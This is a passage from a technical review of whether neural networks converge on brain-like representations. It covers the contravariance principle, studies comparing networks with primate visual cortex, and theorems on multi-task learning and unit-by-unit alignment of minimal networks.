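"No" here means there is no reason to expect a resemblance. A network could still arrive at the brain's solution by chance, or because its designers copied part of it.

Biologists can recognise the convergent case when distant relatives evolve the same solution separately, as several lineages did with fins. The unique and contingent cases are much harder to tell apart, since in both, all living animals with the ability share one solution. If a structure has stayed the same for millions of years, the task may require it, or an early ancestor may have acquired it and its descendants had no easy way to change it. The similarity between human and macaque visual cortex is consistent with either explanation, because the two species inherited it from a common ancestor.

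Trained networks can help distinguish these cases because researchers can repeat the search for a solution. If networks with varied designs and training all end up resembling IT, the unique and convergent cases become more likely. If some perform just as well but work differently, IT is probably one solution among several.

### Hard tasks and small networks

Because of this principle, Cao and Yamins recommend using a difficult, natural task from the start, both for training models and for choosing the pictures that animals see. Neuroscientists often start with the simplest version of a task and plan to make it realistic later. But a simplified task may have many dissimilar solutions, so models that work quite differently will all fit the data.

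In the 2014 experiment, for example, a readout from V4 recognised objects as well as one from IT when every object had a fixed position, size and orientation, and several older hand-designed models came close. When the objects varied fully, V4 and all the older models fell far behind IT, which clearly showed differences between the representations that the easier images had not revealed.

They also recommend using networks just large enough to solve the task, which restricts the solutions even if the task is simple. They cite the fruit fly, which tracks its heading with a small circuit that seems close to optimal. This was part of the main argument in their first version, but they moved it to a footnote in the revision. They caution that the design principles of such small circuits may not carry over to larger networks.

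Huh and colleagues' capacity hypothesis seems to predict the opposite, that bigger models will be more alike. Both could be right, because a tight limit on size reduces the number of possible solutions, while extra size may help training reach the best one more reliably. But a bigger network can generally do whatever a smaller one can and more, so if Huh and colleagues are right about large models, a shortage of solutions can't be the reason.

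### Later and larger models

The relation that Yamins and colleagues found in 2014 held for several years as networks improved. Researchers tracked it with Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by how well they predict neural and behavioural data. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that the relation ended at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when the best networks explained about half the variance in IT. Beyond that point, more accurate networks have tended to predict IT less well.

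Anyone can submit a network to Brain-Score, and submitters often don't say how they trained theirs. Linsley and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with hundreds of public networks, all adapted to ImageNet in a standard way, and another set of IT recordings, and found the same reversal. Of these networks, 111 (30%) recognised objects as accurately as people, and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

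To find out why, they asked people to mark the parts of each picture that help to identify the object, and compared these with the parts that most affected each network's answer. The closest network accounted for about half the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks agreed with people less and relied more on features such as background textures. Some features that can help to predict a photograph's label, such as watermarks, wouldn't help a monkey find fruit.

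This counts against the contravariance principle. Reaching 80% accuracy is a harder task than reaching 70% by Cao and Yamins's own definition, yet the networks engineers found that reached 80% were less like the brain. Cao and Yamins could reply that primate vision didn't evolve to label internet photographs with very high accuracy. If so, reaching 70% would resemble the brain's task much more closely than improving beyond 70% does, and nobody had identified that boundary before seeing the data.

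Linsley and colleagues also showed that training can restore some of the likeness. They "harmonized" networks by rewarding them for relying on the same parts of a picture as people do, and these networks predicted IT significantly better. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023), an earlier paper from Linsley's team, reports that such networks avoid the trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and neural prediction. High accuracy is therefore compatible with both more and less brain-like representations, and the task doesn't determine which a network learns. This finding matters more to the argument from tasks than the reversed trend does, because it concerns which solutions exist as well as which ones engineers happen to find.

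The public networks differ in many ways besides size. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) describes a more controlled experiment, with more than 600 networks trained from scratch on varying amounts of data. As networks and datasets grew, the match to neural activity improved and then levelled off without declining, while the match to primate behaviour kept improving. Something other than size may therefore have caused the decline among public networks, though Linsley and colleagues found no design choice, including the training data, that explained the differences among the more accurate ones. The controlled experiment also shows that networks can become more like primates in their behaviour without matching the brain's activity any better.

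Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalize the principle in *Contravariance Theory*. They concede that it isn't obvious how strongly such correlations support inferring convergent evolution.

### Equal scores from different networks

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, tested whether a high score means that a network works like the brain. They compared 47 networks with 19 visual areas, using functional MRI scans of ten people watching about 1,100 three-second video clips. Functional MRI tracks blood flow in small blocks of tissue and can't resolve single neurons.

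V-JEPA 2, a family of networks that learn from video without labels, had the best overall scores. Versions of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, did about as well, as did VGGT, which works out the three-dimensional structure of a scene. For most areas, several networks scored too close to the best one to tell them apart.

This doesn't necessarily mean that different training converges on the same brain-like representation, because two networks can each predict half the variance in a brain area and predict different halves. Höfling and colleagues therefore looked at how each area relates to all the others. They measured how well one person's activity in an area such as V1 matched another person's activity in each of the 19 areas. The resulting profiles of 19 scores were very consistent from person to person. A network layer that really resembles V1 should have V1's profile,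 so it should match V1 better than it matches the later areas.

No network reproduced these profiles as well as one brain reproduces another's. V-JEPA 2 reproduced them poorly for most areas despite its high overall scores. When Höfling and colleagues required both a good score and a good profile, far fewer networks remained candidates for most areas.

Those results use representational similarity analysis, which, like linear CKA, compares two tables of similarities between inputs. With a linear fit, the best networks predicted a person's brain responses at least as well as another person's brain did in almost all areas. By the standard that Cao and Yamins proposed, that makes them as good as another brain. However, the networks have an advantage, because their activations contain no scanner noise, whereas both people's data do. When Höfling and colleagues used the average of nine people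 to predict the tenth, the level to beat was substantially higher.

Höfling and colleagues suggest a different explanation for the old correlation between accuracy and neural prediction. Natural scenes have strong statistical regularities, and any system that adapts to them may acquire some of the same general-purpose features. Brains and moderately good networks could share those features and still recognise objects in different ways. If so, the partial match is evidence that brains and networks have adapted to similar scenes, but much weaker evidence that object recognition has only one kind of solution.

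### Whether a predictive model explains anything

Some critics say that these networks only fit curves to neural data. The predictions do require fitting a regression from the network's units to the recorded neurons, but Cao and Yamins reply that predicting one monkey's neurons from another's requires one too. Many alternatives also did worse with the same freedom to fit, including untrained networks, the wrong layers of trained networks, and neurons from other brain areas.

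They back this up with a version of the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that a theory's success at difficult predictions would be a miracle if the theory had got nothing right. Their example, from the philosopher Ronald Giere, is the structure of DNA. X-rays of DNA produced a pattern of spots that was likely if Watson and Crick's model was roughly correct and very unlikely otherwise. The argument needs both conditions, and the second now looks doubtful for networks, since Höfling and colleagues found that networks with quite different relations to the brain can predict an area equally well.

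Cao and Yamins agree that predicting a system's behaviour isn't enough to explain it. Other researchers fitted a seven-layer network to the behaviour of a single neuron. It predicts the neuron's output very well, but Cao and Yamins don't count it as a model of how the cell works because its layers don't correspond to any parts of the cell. They think a good model must perform the task itself on new inputs, and its parts must map onto the brain's parts as one brain's parts map onto another's.

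They also want to explain why IT neurons respond as they do by showing that object recognition requires it, much as a biologist can explain a fin by saying that an animal of that size couldn't swim well without something similar. This kind of explanation doesn't need a short equation for the network, which partly answers Chirimuuta's argument in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* that greater predictive accuracy comes with less understanding. But the explanation works only in the unique and convergent cases, because if recognition has several kinds of solution, the task can't explain why the brain has this one.

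In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues consider the title question too vague to answer as it stands. They recommend asking which features of a model someone attributes to the brain, and whether the brain has those features. For instance, a researcher might claim that successive layers correspond to successive brain areas without claiming that brains learn as networks do. They cite a 2022 experiment by Sexton and Love that counts against the claim about layers. The experiment resembled stitching, but used recorded brain activity in place of a second network. Even activity from earlier visual areas reproduced the network's recognition performance only when they mapped it to a late layer.

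A separate objection is that the same function can be realised in different ways. Cao and Yamins accept this. A network with one enormous layer can provably approximate anything a deep network does, and they agree that such a network wouldn't explain the visual system, because no linear map would connect its single layer to the brain's series of areas. But the one-layer network performs the task well, so ruling it out requires a limit on size or design, or a comparison with the brain.

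In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić argues that comparison with the brain may rule out too few models. Objects with similar shapes often have similar textures, so a system that tracks texture can have nearly the same table of similarities as one that tracks shape. People rely mainly on shape, while many networks rely on texture, and Grujičić points to texture-based networks that match human IT as well as others do. The result can also depend on how researchers measure the distance between two responses. Euclidean distance takes account of a response's overall strength, which correlation ignores, and researchers rarely check which measure is relevant to recognition.

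She suggests testing whether a similarity measure can predict which networks make the same mistakes. Another option follows from Cao and Yamins's own advice to use harder tasks. If the task is to name animals by their shape, and the pictures include cats with the texture of an elephant, a system that tracks only texture will fail. Its table of similarities will also no longer look like that of a system that tracks shape.

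## How many tasks it takes to fix a representation

Nobody knows how much networks that recognise objects in photographs could differ from one another, so it is hard to tell how much the task constrains them. The question has an exact answer in a simpler setting, where a few hidden variables determine each input and every task depends on those variables. For example, the fruit in a set of pictures might vary only in size and ripeness. A network receives the pixels, which mix the two variables in a complicated way, and must answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the fruit is ready to eat or worth its price. If the questions are varied enough, any network that answers them with exactly the right degree of confidence must represent both size and ripeness.

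### A theorem about yes-or-no questions

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, prove this for any number $D$ of hidden variables. The variables give each input a position $x$ in a $D$-dimensional space, and the network makes $t$ observations of it. Each observation adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the position, then scrambles the result with a fixed function. The function can be highly nonlinear, but it must never turn two different positions into the same observation. The theorem has four further conditions:

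- Each task asks whether $c \cdot x > b$, where $c$ is a vector of length 1 and $b$ is a number. The boundary between yes and no is therefore a straight line if $D = 2$ and a flat plane if $D = 3$. The vector $c$, called the normal, is perpendicular to it.
- The normals span the space, meaning that no direction is perpendicular to all of them. This takes at least $D$ tasks.
- The noise is greater than zero.
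- For every task, the network outputs the exact probability that the answer is yes, given its observations.

The internal state of any such network must determine $\mu$, the average of the noisy positions before scrambling, which is the best available estimate of $x$. Classifiers usually compute a score for each task and turn it into a probability with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. If a network does this, a linear readout can recover $\mu$ almost exactly. The result holds whatever the network's design or training method.

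### Finding the point from two answers

The proof works by converting each probability into a distance. If $k$ is the distance from the boundary to $\mu$, counted as positive on the yes side, the correct output is

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{k}{\sigma/\sqrt{t}}\right), \qquad k = c \cdot \mu - b$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The quantity $\sigma/\sqrt{t}$ is the uncertainty that remains after averaging $t$ observations, and it serves as the unit of distance. Since $\Phi(1)$ is about 0.84, an output of 0.84 places $\mu$ one noise unit beyond the boundary. An output of 0.92 places it 1.4 units beyond.

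Suppose there are two hidden variables and two tasks, whose boundaries pass through the origin and have normals (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If the outputs are 0.84 and 0.92, the position in noise units must satisfy

$$\mu_1 = 1, \qquad 0.6\,\mu_1 + 0.8\,\mu_2 = 1.4$$

The only solution is the point (1, 1). With only the task whose normal is (1, 0), every point on the line $\mu_1 = 1$ would require the same output, so the network could represent them all identically. Vafidis and colleagues compare the method to locating a phone from its distances to several cell towers.

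Once two tasks have fixed the point, a third adds no information. If the third task's boundary also passes through the origin and has normal (0.8, −0.6), the point's distance from it must be 0.2 and the output must be 0.58. For a perfect network, a thousand tasks about the same two variables therefore rule out no more representations than two well-chosen tasks do.

The theorem depends on the noise. Without it, a perfect network would output only 0 or 1, which shows which side of the boundary a point is on but not how far away it is, and two tasks would only divide the plane into four regions. The theorem is strong because it requires exact confidence, a much stricter condition than correct answers.

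Extra tasks do help real networks, which are only approximately right. Vafidis and colleagues show that if the errors in the outputs are independent and average zero, the error in the recovered point shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ tasks. The directions of the boundaries matter too. The normals (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1) span the plane but are so nearly parallel that an error of 0.05 in the distance from the second boundary moves the recovered point by 0.5.

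### How alike two such networks would be

Two networks can satisfy the theorem without sharing any tasks. Suppose network A learns the tasks with normals (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), while network B learns those with normals (0, 1) and (0.8, −0.6). Each pair of tasks determines the point, so a linear map can convert either network's scores into the other's almost exactly. This is the most favorable case for the Anna Karenina argument so far, because networks trained on different tasks end up with matching representations.

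However, if the two hidden variables vary independently and by the same amount, the linear CKA between A's and B's scores is only 0.47, because A's tasks give most weight to one diagonal of the plane and B's to the other. If both networks learn many more tasks, with normals spread evenly over all directions, the imbalance disappears and CKA approaches 1. So $D$ tasks can fix the scores up to a linear map, but fixing their proportions takes many more.

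In a related result, Vafidis and colleagues prove that with random boundaries and many more tasks than hidden variables, the directions from which a readout recovers the different variables become perpendicular. But their proof treats the scores as the internal state. A trained network computes the scores from an earlier layer of units, using adjustable weights. As with the tetrahedra, the weights can undo any stretching of that layer, so the directions of the hidden variables needn't be perpendicular there. The layer can also contain information that doesn't affect the scores.

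Two representations can match perfectly under a linear map and still differ in a way that matters when they are used. *DSReg* (2026) gives the example of a model that mixes an object's position with the lighting. This model can predict the scene as well as one that separates them, but a controller that changes one of its variables can't move the object without also changing the light.

Restricting the format of the representation can remove this freedom. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) studies hidden variables that are categories, such as an object's type or colour. In its networks, the layer before the readout consists of groups of units, and only the most active unit in each group stays on. The paper proves that if such a network solves enough independent tasks perfectly, each group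 must represent one variable and each unit one category. Only the order of the groups and units remains free. The proof assumes that the groups match the hidden variables in number and size, so the designer has to know these in advance. Training didn't always find the solution. With five variables of five categories each and 30 tasks, three of five runs solved the tasks perfectly.

### What training produces

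Vafidis and colleagues tested their theorem on recurrent networks, which take in observations one at a time and update an internal state, and on small transformers, the design behind most language models. The networks received 20 noisy observations of each point and learned from yes-or-no labels alone, without being given the probabilities or the hidden variables. The researchers then froze each network, fitted a linear readout of the hidden variables using points from three quadrants of the plane, and tested it on points from the fourth.

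For the recurrent networks, the readout accounted for a median of 96% of the variance in the unseen quadrant, compared with 97% when fitted on all four. Noise alone limits the score to about 98%. When the researchers varied the number of hidden variables, readouts did badly when there were fewer tasks than variables. Transformers did almost perfectly as soon as the number of tasks reached the number of variables. Recurrent networks improved abruptly at that point if there were few variables, and more gradually if there were many.

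Factors other than the number of tasks also affected the representation. Recurrent networks trained on three tasks with extra noise did as well as networks trained on twelve with less, even though the extra noise lowered their accuracy during training. In transformers, the directions of the hidden variables were already close to perpendicular with only as many tasks as variables, far fewer than the proof requires. The network's design therefore seems to affect the representation too.

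The two designs also differed in sparsity, which the readout didn't reveal. Only about 10% of a recurrent network's units were active at any moment, while the transformers' activity wasn't sparse. In both, single units typically responded to more than one hidden variable. Vafidis and colleagues compared each network with the hidden variables but didn't measure its alignment with other networks, so their experiments support only similarity up to a linear readout.

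Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, had already found the effect in networks without recurrence. They call a representation abstract if a readout fitted on one part of the range of inputs still works on another. They scrambled five hidden variables into an input with close to 200 dimensions and trained ten networks for each number of tasks.

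With one task, the representation collapsed onto a single line. With eight tasks, a linear classifier fitted to a new task on half of the space was more than 90% accurate on the other half. With nine, a linear readout of the variables' exact values accounted for over 80% of their variance in the other half. When each task provided labels in only half of the space, both results required 14 tasks. These numbers are larger than five but still modest, and the training labels did not specify the exact values.

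The tasks still allowed other representations. A linear readout could already perform random tasks of this kind well from the scrambled input, so a network could have kept the input's arrangement and still succeeded. Johnston and Fusi gave some networks layers as wide as the input, which was wide enough to keep that arrangement, but their representations became abstract anyway. Their explanation is that training strengthens whatever part of the representation resembles the required answers. The answers to many tasks about five variables vary in only about five independent ways, so a five-dimensional arrangement comes to dominate.

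*A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2025) proves a version of this for networks that must output the hidden yes-or-no variables themselves. With two such variables, a network can solve the tasks with either the square or the tetrahedron, but if training also penalises large weights, the best solutions have the square's parallel sides.

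The inputs matter as well. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study shape and colour in a simple linear network, where they can solve the course of training exactly. They measure the cosine of the angle between the shape direction among red objects and the shape direction among blue ones, which is 1 for a square. At the end of training it is

$$\alpha = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}$$

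Here $\nu_x$ is the strength of the "exactly one?" pattern in the inputs relative to the shape pattern, and $\nu_y$ is the same ratio for the required outputs. If both ratios are a quarter, the cosine is only 0.6. If either is zero, the directions are parallel. In networks whose units replace negative values with zero, the result depends more on the inputs and less on the outputs. In a convolutional network that Yang and colleagues trained on pictures of three-dimensional shapes, the cosine levelled off well below 1.

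### Which tasks a network learns

A thousand tasks about size and ripeness do not constrain how a network represents a third hidden variable, such as the fruit's colour. One network might discard colour and another might represent it in detail, and both could perform every task perfectly. The useful count is therefore the number of independent directions among the normals. Johnston and Fusi predict that animals trained on tasks about three out of five variables will represent those three abstractly, while the other two will remain in the neural activity but not in abstract form.

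The form of the tasks matters too. Johnston and Fusi divided the range of each of the five variables into two or three parts, giving 32 or 243 compartments, and randomly labelled each compartment yes or no. Networks trained only on such tasks didn't develop abstract representations, because the answers to one task are little help in predicting the answers to another. Training on many such tasks might still make networks' representations alike in some other format, but the experiment didn't measure this. Networks that also learned 15 tasks with flat boundaries developed strongly abstract representations, even when they learned more than 45 of the random tasks.

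Tasks also constrain one another only if they share variables. Learning to judge fruit doesn't constrain how a network represents chess positions, even if the network does both. Huh and colleagues accept that a system for predicting protein structures may have little in common with one for keeping a car in its lane. They restrict their argument to systems that perform well at many tasks, and concede that special-purpose systems may use shortcuts or representations detached from reality. Even tasks that share variables may not constrain one another if a network performs them one at a time on cue, since it can then handle each task in a separate part of the network.

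Whether learning many tasks makes two models represent the world alike depends on how often new tasks reuse the variables of earlier ones. Models with quite different training can end up representing the same variables if their tasks all depend on the same few. But if most new tasks depend on new variables, two models trained on different tasks may share little, however many tasks each has learned. The experiments can't show which is true of the tasks that language models learn, because the researchers chose the variables first and then built every task from them.

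Critics of convergence also question whether the world has one privileged set of variables to find. The theorem doesn't single one out, since size and ripeness could be replaced by their sum and difference and the boundaries would still be flat. A more serious problem is that the same thing can have several useful descriptions. Temperature and pressure are enough to predict whether a balloon will burst, but predicting which molecules will collide requires their positions and velocities. A model trained on balloon tasks and one trained on molecule tasks could each represent everything its tasks require and still have very different variables.

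Vafidis and colleagues partly accept this. They expect richer tasks to produce more detailed representations, and they list their assumption that the world separates into distinct factors as a limitation. They still suggest that task diversity is the key factor behind the convergence Huh and colleagues describe. Their theorem supports this for models whose tasks span the same variables at the same level of detail, but it gives no reason to think that all useful tasks do.

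## Theorems on minimal networks that solve hard tasks

The theorem of Vafidis and colleagues guarantees a match between two networks only up to a linear map, so individual units in one needn't correspond to units in the other. Yamins and Nayebi formalize Cao and Yamins's principle in *Contravariance Theory* and prove that, under certain conditions, networks that match linearly must also match unit by unit.

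The theorems concern the weighted sum that each unit computes before applying its nonlinearity. Two networks have weak alignment at a layer if a linear map plus a shift turns one network's weighted sums into the other's for every input. The map must send different vectors to different vectors, so that no information is lost. The networks have strong alignment if each unit in one has its own partner in the other with the same weighted sum, up to rescaling.

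The main theorems cover the nonlinearities ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU with the formula $\log(1+e^t)$. Softplus partners must have exactly the same weighted sum, but ReLU partners may differ in scale, because doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it changes nothing downstream. Two ReLU networks with complete strong alignment can therefore still scale their units differently, and the linear CKA between them can be well below 1.

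### Used units and difficulty

A ReLU unit outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative and outputs the sum itself when it is positive, so its graph bends at zero. Yamins and Nayebi count a unit as used if the task's inputs fall on both sides of the bend and the next layer gives the unit's output some weight. A unit whose sum is positive for every input isn't used, because it only passes the sum along, which takes no nonlinearity. Two units that bend in the same place count as one. Softplus curves everywhere instead of bending sharply, so a softplus unit counts if its sum varies, the next layer gives its output some weight, and it doesn't duplicate or cancel what other units contribute.

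In these theorems, the measure of a task's difficulty is $m$, the smallest number of used units in a given layer among all networks of a given design whose loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is below some limit. If some network with 300 used units in that layer meets the limit and none with fewer does, $m$ is 300.

This agrees with Cao and Yamins's definition of difficulty, because the lowest count in a smaller set of solutions can't be lower than the lowest count in a larger set that contains it. Adding a task therefore never reduces $m$, though it may leave $m$ unchanged. The new measure can also rank tasks that the old definition couldn't, such as recognising shapes and recognising colours. But the ranking may change with the layer and the design of the network.

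Estimating $m$ for a real network is difficult. Yamins and Nayebi suggest removing units, or retraining with a narrower layer, to see when performance suffers. Such experiments can set an upper limit on $m$. If a network still works with 100 units in the layer, $m$ is at most 100. They are much worse at setting a lower limit, because when a network with 100 units fails, another network with 100 units might still succeed, even if training never finds it.

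### How a linear match fixes the units

Suppose a layer has two ReLU units. In network A their weighted sums are $x$ and $y$, and in network B they are $x+y$ and $x-y$. The networks match linearly at this layer, since each pair of sums is a linear function of the other, but no unit in A matches a unit in B.

As $x$ increases from −1 to 1 with $y$ fixed at 0.5, one unit's output in network A changes slope at $x = 0$. In network B, one unit's output changes slope at $x = -0.5$ and the other's at $x = 0.5$. The next layer takes weighted sums of these outputs, so if it uses these units, its values change slope at the same points. A linear map can mix and rescale those values, but it can't move the points where the slope changes. It also can't remove those changes if it maps different vectors to different vectors. The two networks therefore can't match linearly at the next layer.

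The first theorem runs this argument in reverse. If two networks match linearly at two adjacent layers, the bends from the earlier layer must be in the same places in both. The place where a unit bends determines its weighted sum up to rescaling, so every used unit in A has its own partner in B. For softplus the proof tracks curvature instead of bends. A network that solves the task has at least $m$ used units in the layer, so if the layer is $d$ units wide,

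$$\text{share of units matched} \ge \frac{m}{d}$$

If a layer has 400 units, the theorem guarantees that at least 75% of them match when the task requires 300 units, and at least 25% when it requires 100. The share can be higher because every unit the network uses has a match, including units the task doesn't require.

This links difficulty to likeness more directly than Cao and Yamins did, because the guaranteed share rises with $m$. But the theorem assumes that the two networks already match linearly at two layers, which is a large part of what the Anna Karenina argument is supposed to establish. The theorem shows that pairs that are alike by one measure are also alike by a stricter one. It doesn't limit how spread out the whole solution set is, because a hard task could have two solutions that no linear map connects, and the theorem wouldn't apply to them however large $m$ is.

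Real networks never match perfectly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. It subtracts a penalty from $m/d$:

$$\frac{m}{d} - \frac{(\lVert W \rVert\,\omega_1 + \omega_2)^2}{\kappa^2 d}$$

Here $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are the errors of the linear match at the earlier and later layers, and $\lVert W \rVert$ is the size of the weights between them. The constant $\kappa$ depends on the family of networks and on how closely two units must agree to count as a match. If training brings two networks steadily closer to a perfect linear match at both layers, then for any accuracy short of perfection, all the required units eventually match to that accuracy.

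The proof shows that $\kappa$ is greater than zero but gives no value for it. For a given pair of networks, the penalty might therefore reduce a guarantee of 75% to 74%, or to nothing. Yamins and Nayebi leave it to future work to calculate such constants, at least approximately.

### Zippering from the last layer back

The second theorem assumes a linear match only at the last of the layers being compared. For minimal networks, it implies that the match spreads back through the earlier layers, which then match unit by unit. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering.

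Each weighted sum at the last layer adds up the bent outputs of the layer before. If two networks match linearly at the last layer, their sums must be the same function of the input after the linear map. In a minimal network, each unit produces a bend somewhere that no other unit in its layer produces. The other network must contain the same bend, and only one of its units can produce it, so the two units can be paired. Once all the units in that layer are paired, the argument repeats one layer earlier.

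Minimality excludes some obvious counterexamples. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t) = t$, two units can pass a number along unchanged. One network could therefore compute its result in the second layer and pass it through the third, while another passed its input through the second layer and computed the result in the third. The two networks would have identical outputs but quite different second layers. The two pass-along units bend in the same place, so a network that contains them isn't minimal.

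The networks don't need to have the same number of layers. In another version of the first theorem, the units of one layer can have partners in several neighbouring layers of a deeper network, provided that no unit's computation is split among several units of the other network.

Under the zippering theorem, two minimal networks that compute the same easy function would match just as well as two that compute the same hard one. A hard task matters only indirectly, by making a network of a given width more likely to need all its units.

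Zippering also starts from outputs that match up to a linear map, which success at the same task doesn't guarantee. Suppose one classifier scores a picture of a frog 10 for frog and 2 for ship, while another scores it 5 and 4. Both give the right answer, but over thousands of pictures their scores may not be related by any linear map. The outputs would match if the task fixed them exactly, as it does when a network must give the exact probability of each answer. Next-word prediction is closer to this case, since the lowest possible loss requires the true probabilities, but real language models only approximate them.

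Yamins and Nayebi conclude that networks that are alike by the loosest measure, performance on the task, must also be alike by the strictest. Their theorems don't prove this, because they don't show that good performance produces a linear match at the last layer.

Both theorems also apply only to networks that solve the same task, so they don't explain why a model trained on pictures should resemble one trained on text, which is the more surprising half of the platonic representation hypothesis. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that the evidence for this resemblance is still mostly empirical, and that the alignment between such models is much lower.

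### How errors grow on the way back

The approximate version of zippering allows for a small error $e$ at the last layer. The share of units in an earlier ReLU layer that match with a score of at least $\theta$, where 1 is perfect, is at least

$$1 - \frac{e^2 \, L_1^2 L_2^2 \cdots L_k^2}{(1-\theta)^2\, d}$$

Here $k$ is the number of layers between the two, and each $L$ limits how much a mismatch can grow from one layer to the one before it. The bound holds only while the error stays below a threshold at each layer.

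Because the factors multiply, the guarantee can disappear within a few layers. In an invented example, every layer has 400 units, every $L$ is 2, the required score is 0.9 and the error at the last layer is 0.1. If the error stays below the thresholds, at least 99% of units match one layer back, 96% two layers back, 84% three layers back and 36% four layers back. Five layers back, the theorem guarantees nothing. The true values of $L$ could be much smaller or larger, but we may learn little about a deep network's early layers from a good match at its output unless that match is extremely close.

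### The exceptional set

Some pairs of minimal networks might still compute the same function in different ways. With softplus, for instance, weights in exact whole-number ratios can create coincidences that the proof doesn't rule out. Yamins and Nayebi argue that all such cases belong to an exceptional set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous range would fall in it with probability zero.

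The general theorem behind this assumes that if coincidences filled a whole region of the space of possible weights, at least one of them would meet the conditions of the matching theorem. This premise is odd because, by the matching theorem, two layers that meet those conditions are the same apart from the order and scale of their units, so they aren't a coincidence. The premise can therefore hold only if no such region exists, which is what the general theorem is meant to prove. Yamins and Nayebi give separate conditions that would support the premise, mostly about how many independent constraints a coincidence would have to satisfy, but someone would have to check these for each kind of network.

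Training might lead to the exceptional set even if that set has measure zero. Weights drawn at random would have no chance of landing in it, but training doesn't draw weights at random. In Ziyin and Chuang's deep linear networks, for example, training favours balanced solutions, even though these have measure zero among all the optimal ones. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason for training to favour their exceptional set, and they list the question as an open problem.

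### Whether real networks are minimal

Nobody knows how close trained networks are to minimal. Large networks seem to have far more weights than they need, which suggests that they aren't close. Yamins and Nayebi reply that $m$ should be compared with the width of a layer, and that a network can have a huge surplus of weights while using most of the units in each layer. They point out that a common vision transformer represents each image patch with only 768 numbers, which isn't many for describing everything that photographs can contain.

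They also point out that the loss on new text keeps falling as developers increase the size of language models, the training data and the computing power. They argue that the extra width shouldn't help if it were unused.

This is a reasonable argument that some of the added width is useful, but it doesn't show that $m$ is close to $d$. A wider network may do better because it is easier to train to a good solution, even though a narrower network with the same loss exists. The narrower network would then determine $m$, which is the lowest count among all possible networks. The falling loss also reflects more data and computing power. A layer in which 70% of the units have distinct functions would benefit from extra width without being minimal.

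Some departures from minimality do little harm. Yamins and Nayebi show that one can delete idle units and merge exact copies, then apply the theorem to what remains. Exact copies don't affect a linear fit, though they can distort similarity scores such as linear CKA. Near-copies are harder to handle because the approximate theorem requires units to differ by a definite margin, and its constants may get worse as that margin shrinks.

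The evidence is even weaker for brains. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they save energy. They conclude that convergence between brains and networks is probably "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks. This conclusion depends on brains being minimal and on a linear match that the theorems assume.

### The saw-tooth pattern in trained networks

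The term zippering comes from an earlier experiment. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani and colleagues trained several copies of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, from different random seeds. The networks learned to recognise individual images without labels. To imitate neurons, each network used a softplus activation function followed by random noise. The team recorded the networks' responses to 10,000 photographs, then used 80% of the photographs to fit linear maps between pairs of networks and the rest to test the maps.

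The networks matched closely at every layer before the nonlinearity, but only moderately well after it, especially in the middle layers. They matched closely again at the next layer's weighted sums, so a plot of the scores through the network has a sawtooth shape.

The linear match between the networks at one layer after another seems to support the theory, but the drop after each nonlinearity shouldn't occur if strong alignment held for all the units. Two softplus units with the same weighted sum also have the same output, so a linear fit would do just as well after the nonlinearity as before it. Yamins and Nayebi take the drop as a sign that the networks use their nonlinearities, arguing that a perfect match afterwards would make the units irrelevant. That can't be right in general, because two identical copies of a network match perfectly after every nonlinearity, however much they use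 it.

Thobani and colleagues also tested a method that pairs the units of one network with similar units of another. It predicted responses worse than a linear map did. The best predictions came from undoing the softplus, applying a linear map that could mix all the units, and applying softplus again. A seven-layer network trained on a million responses did not do substantially better. So these networks seem to approximately satisfy the premise of the first theorem but show little of the unit-by-unit match described in its conclusion.

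The theorem is correct, but it may guarantee little in this case. The small remaining errors in the linear match may be enough to cancel the guarantee, or the task may require only a small share of the units. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Other comparisons have found some similarity between units. Yamins and Nayebi cite experiments in which matching vision networks unit by unit gave scores meaningfully above chance. Many networks trained on photographs also develop similar edge detectors in their first layer. Thobani and colleagues suspect an intermediate case, in which linear mixing is confined to limited groups of directions.

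### Transformers

A transformer consists of a series of blocks. In each block, an attention branch moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP branch processes each position separately with a layer of nonlinear units. Both branches read from the residual stream, a running vector for each position, and add their results to it.

Yamins and Nayebi find that their results hold for both branches. In the MLP branch, individual units match, for the same reason as before. In the attention branch, the match is between heads, the attention mechanisms that run in parallel. A head scores how relevant one position is to another by multiplying a query vector by a key vector. Doubling every query and halving every key leaves the scores unchanged, as do more complicated recodings. The individual numbers inside a head therefore have no fixed meaning, but one can still compare heads by the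 positions they attend to and by their outputs.

In the residual stream, only a linear match spreads back through the network, because no nonlinearity acts on the coordinates one at a time to distinguish a single coordinate from a mixture of several. In 2025, Chaitanya Kapoor and colleagues found no evidence of matching units in vision transformers, which seemed to count against the theory. Yamins and Nayebi reply that this comparison used the residual stream, where the theory predicts no such match. The same comparison on MLP units would be a much better test.

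### A theorem that starts from performance

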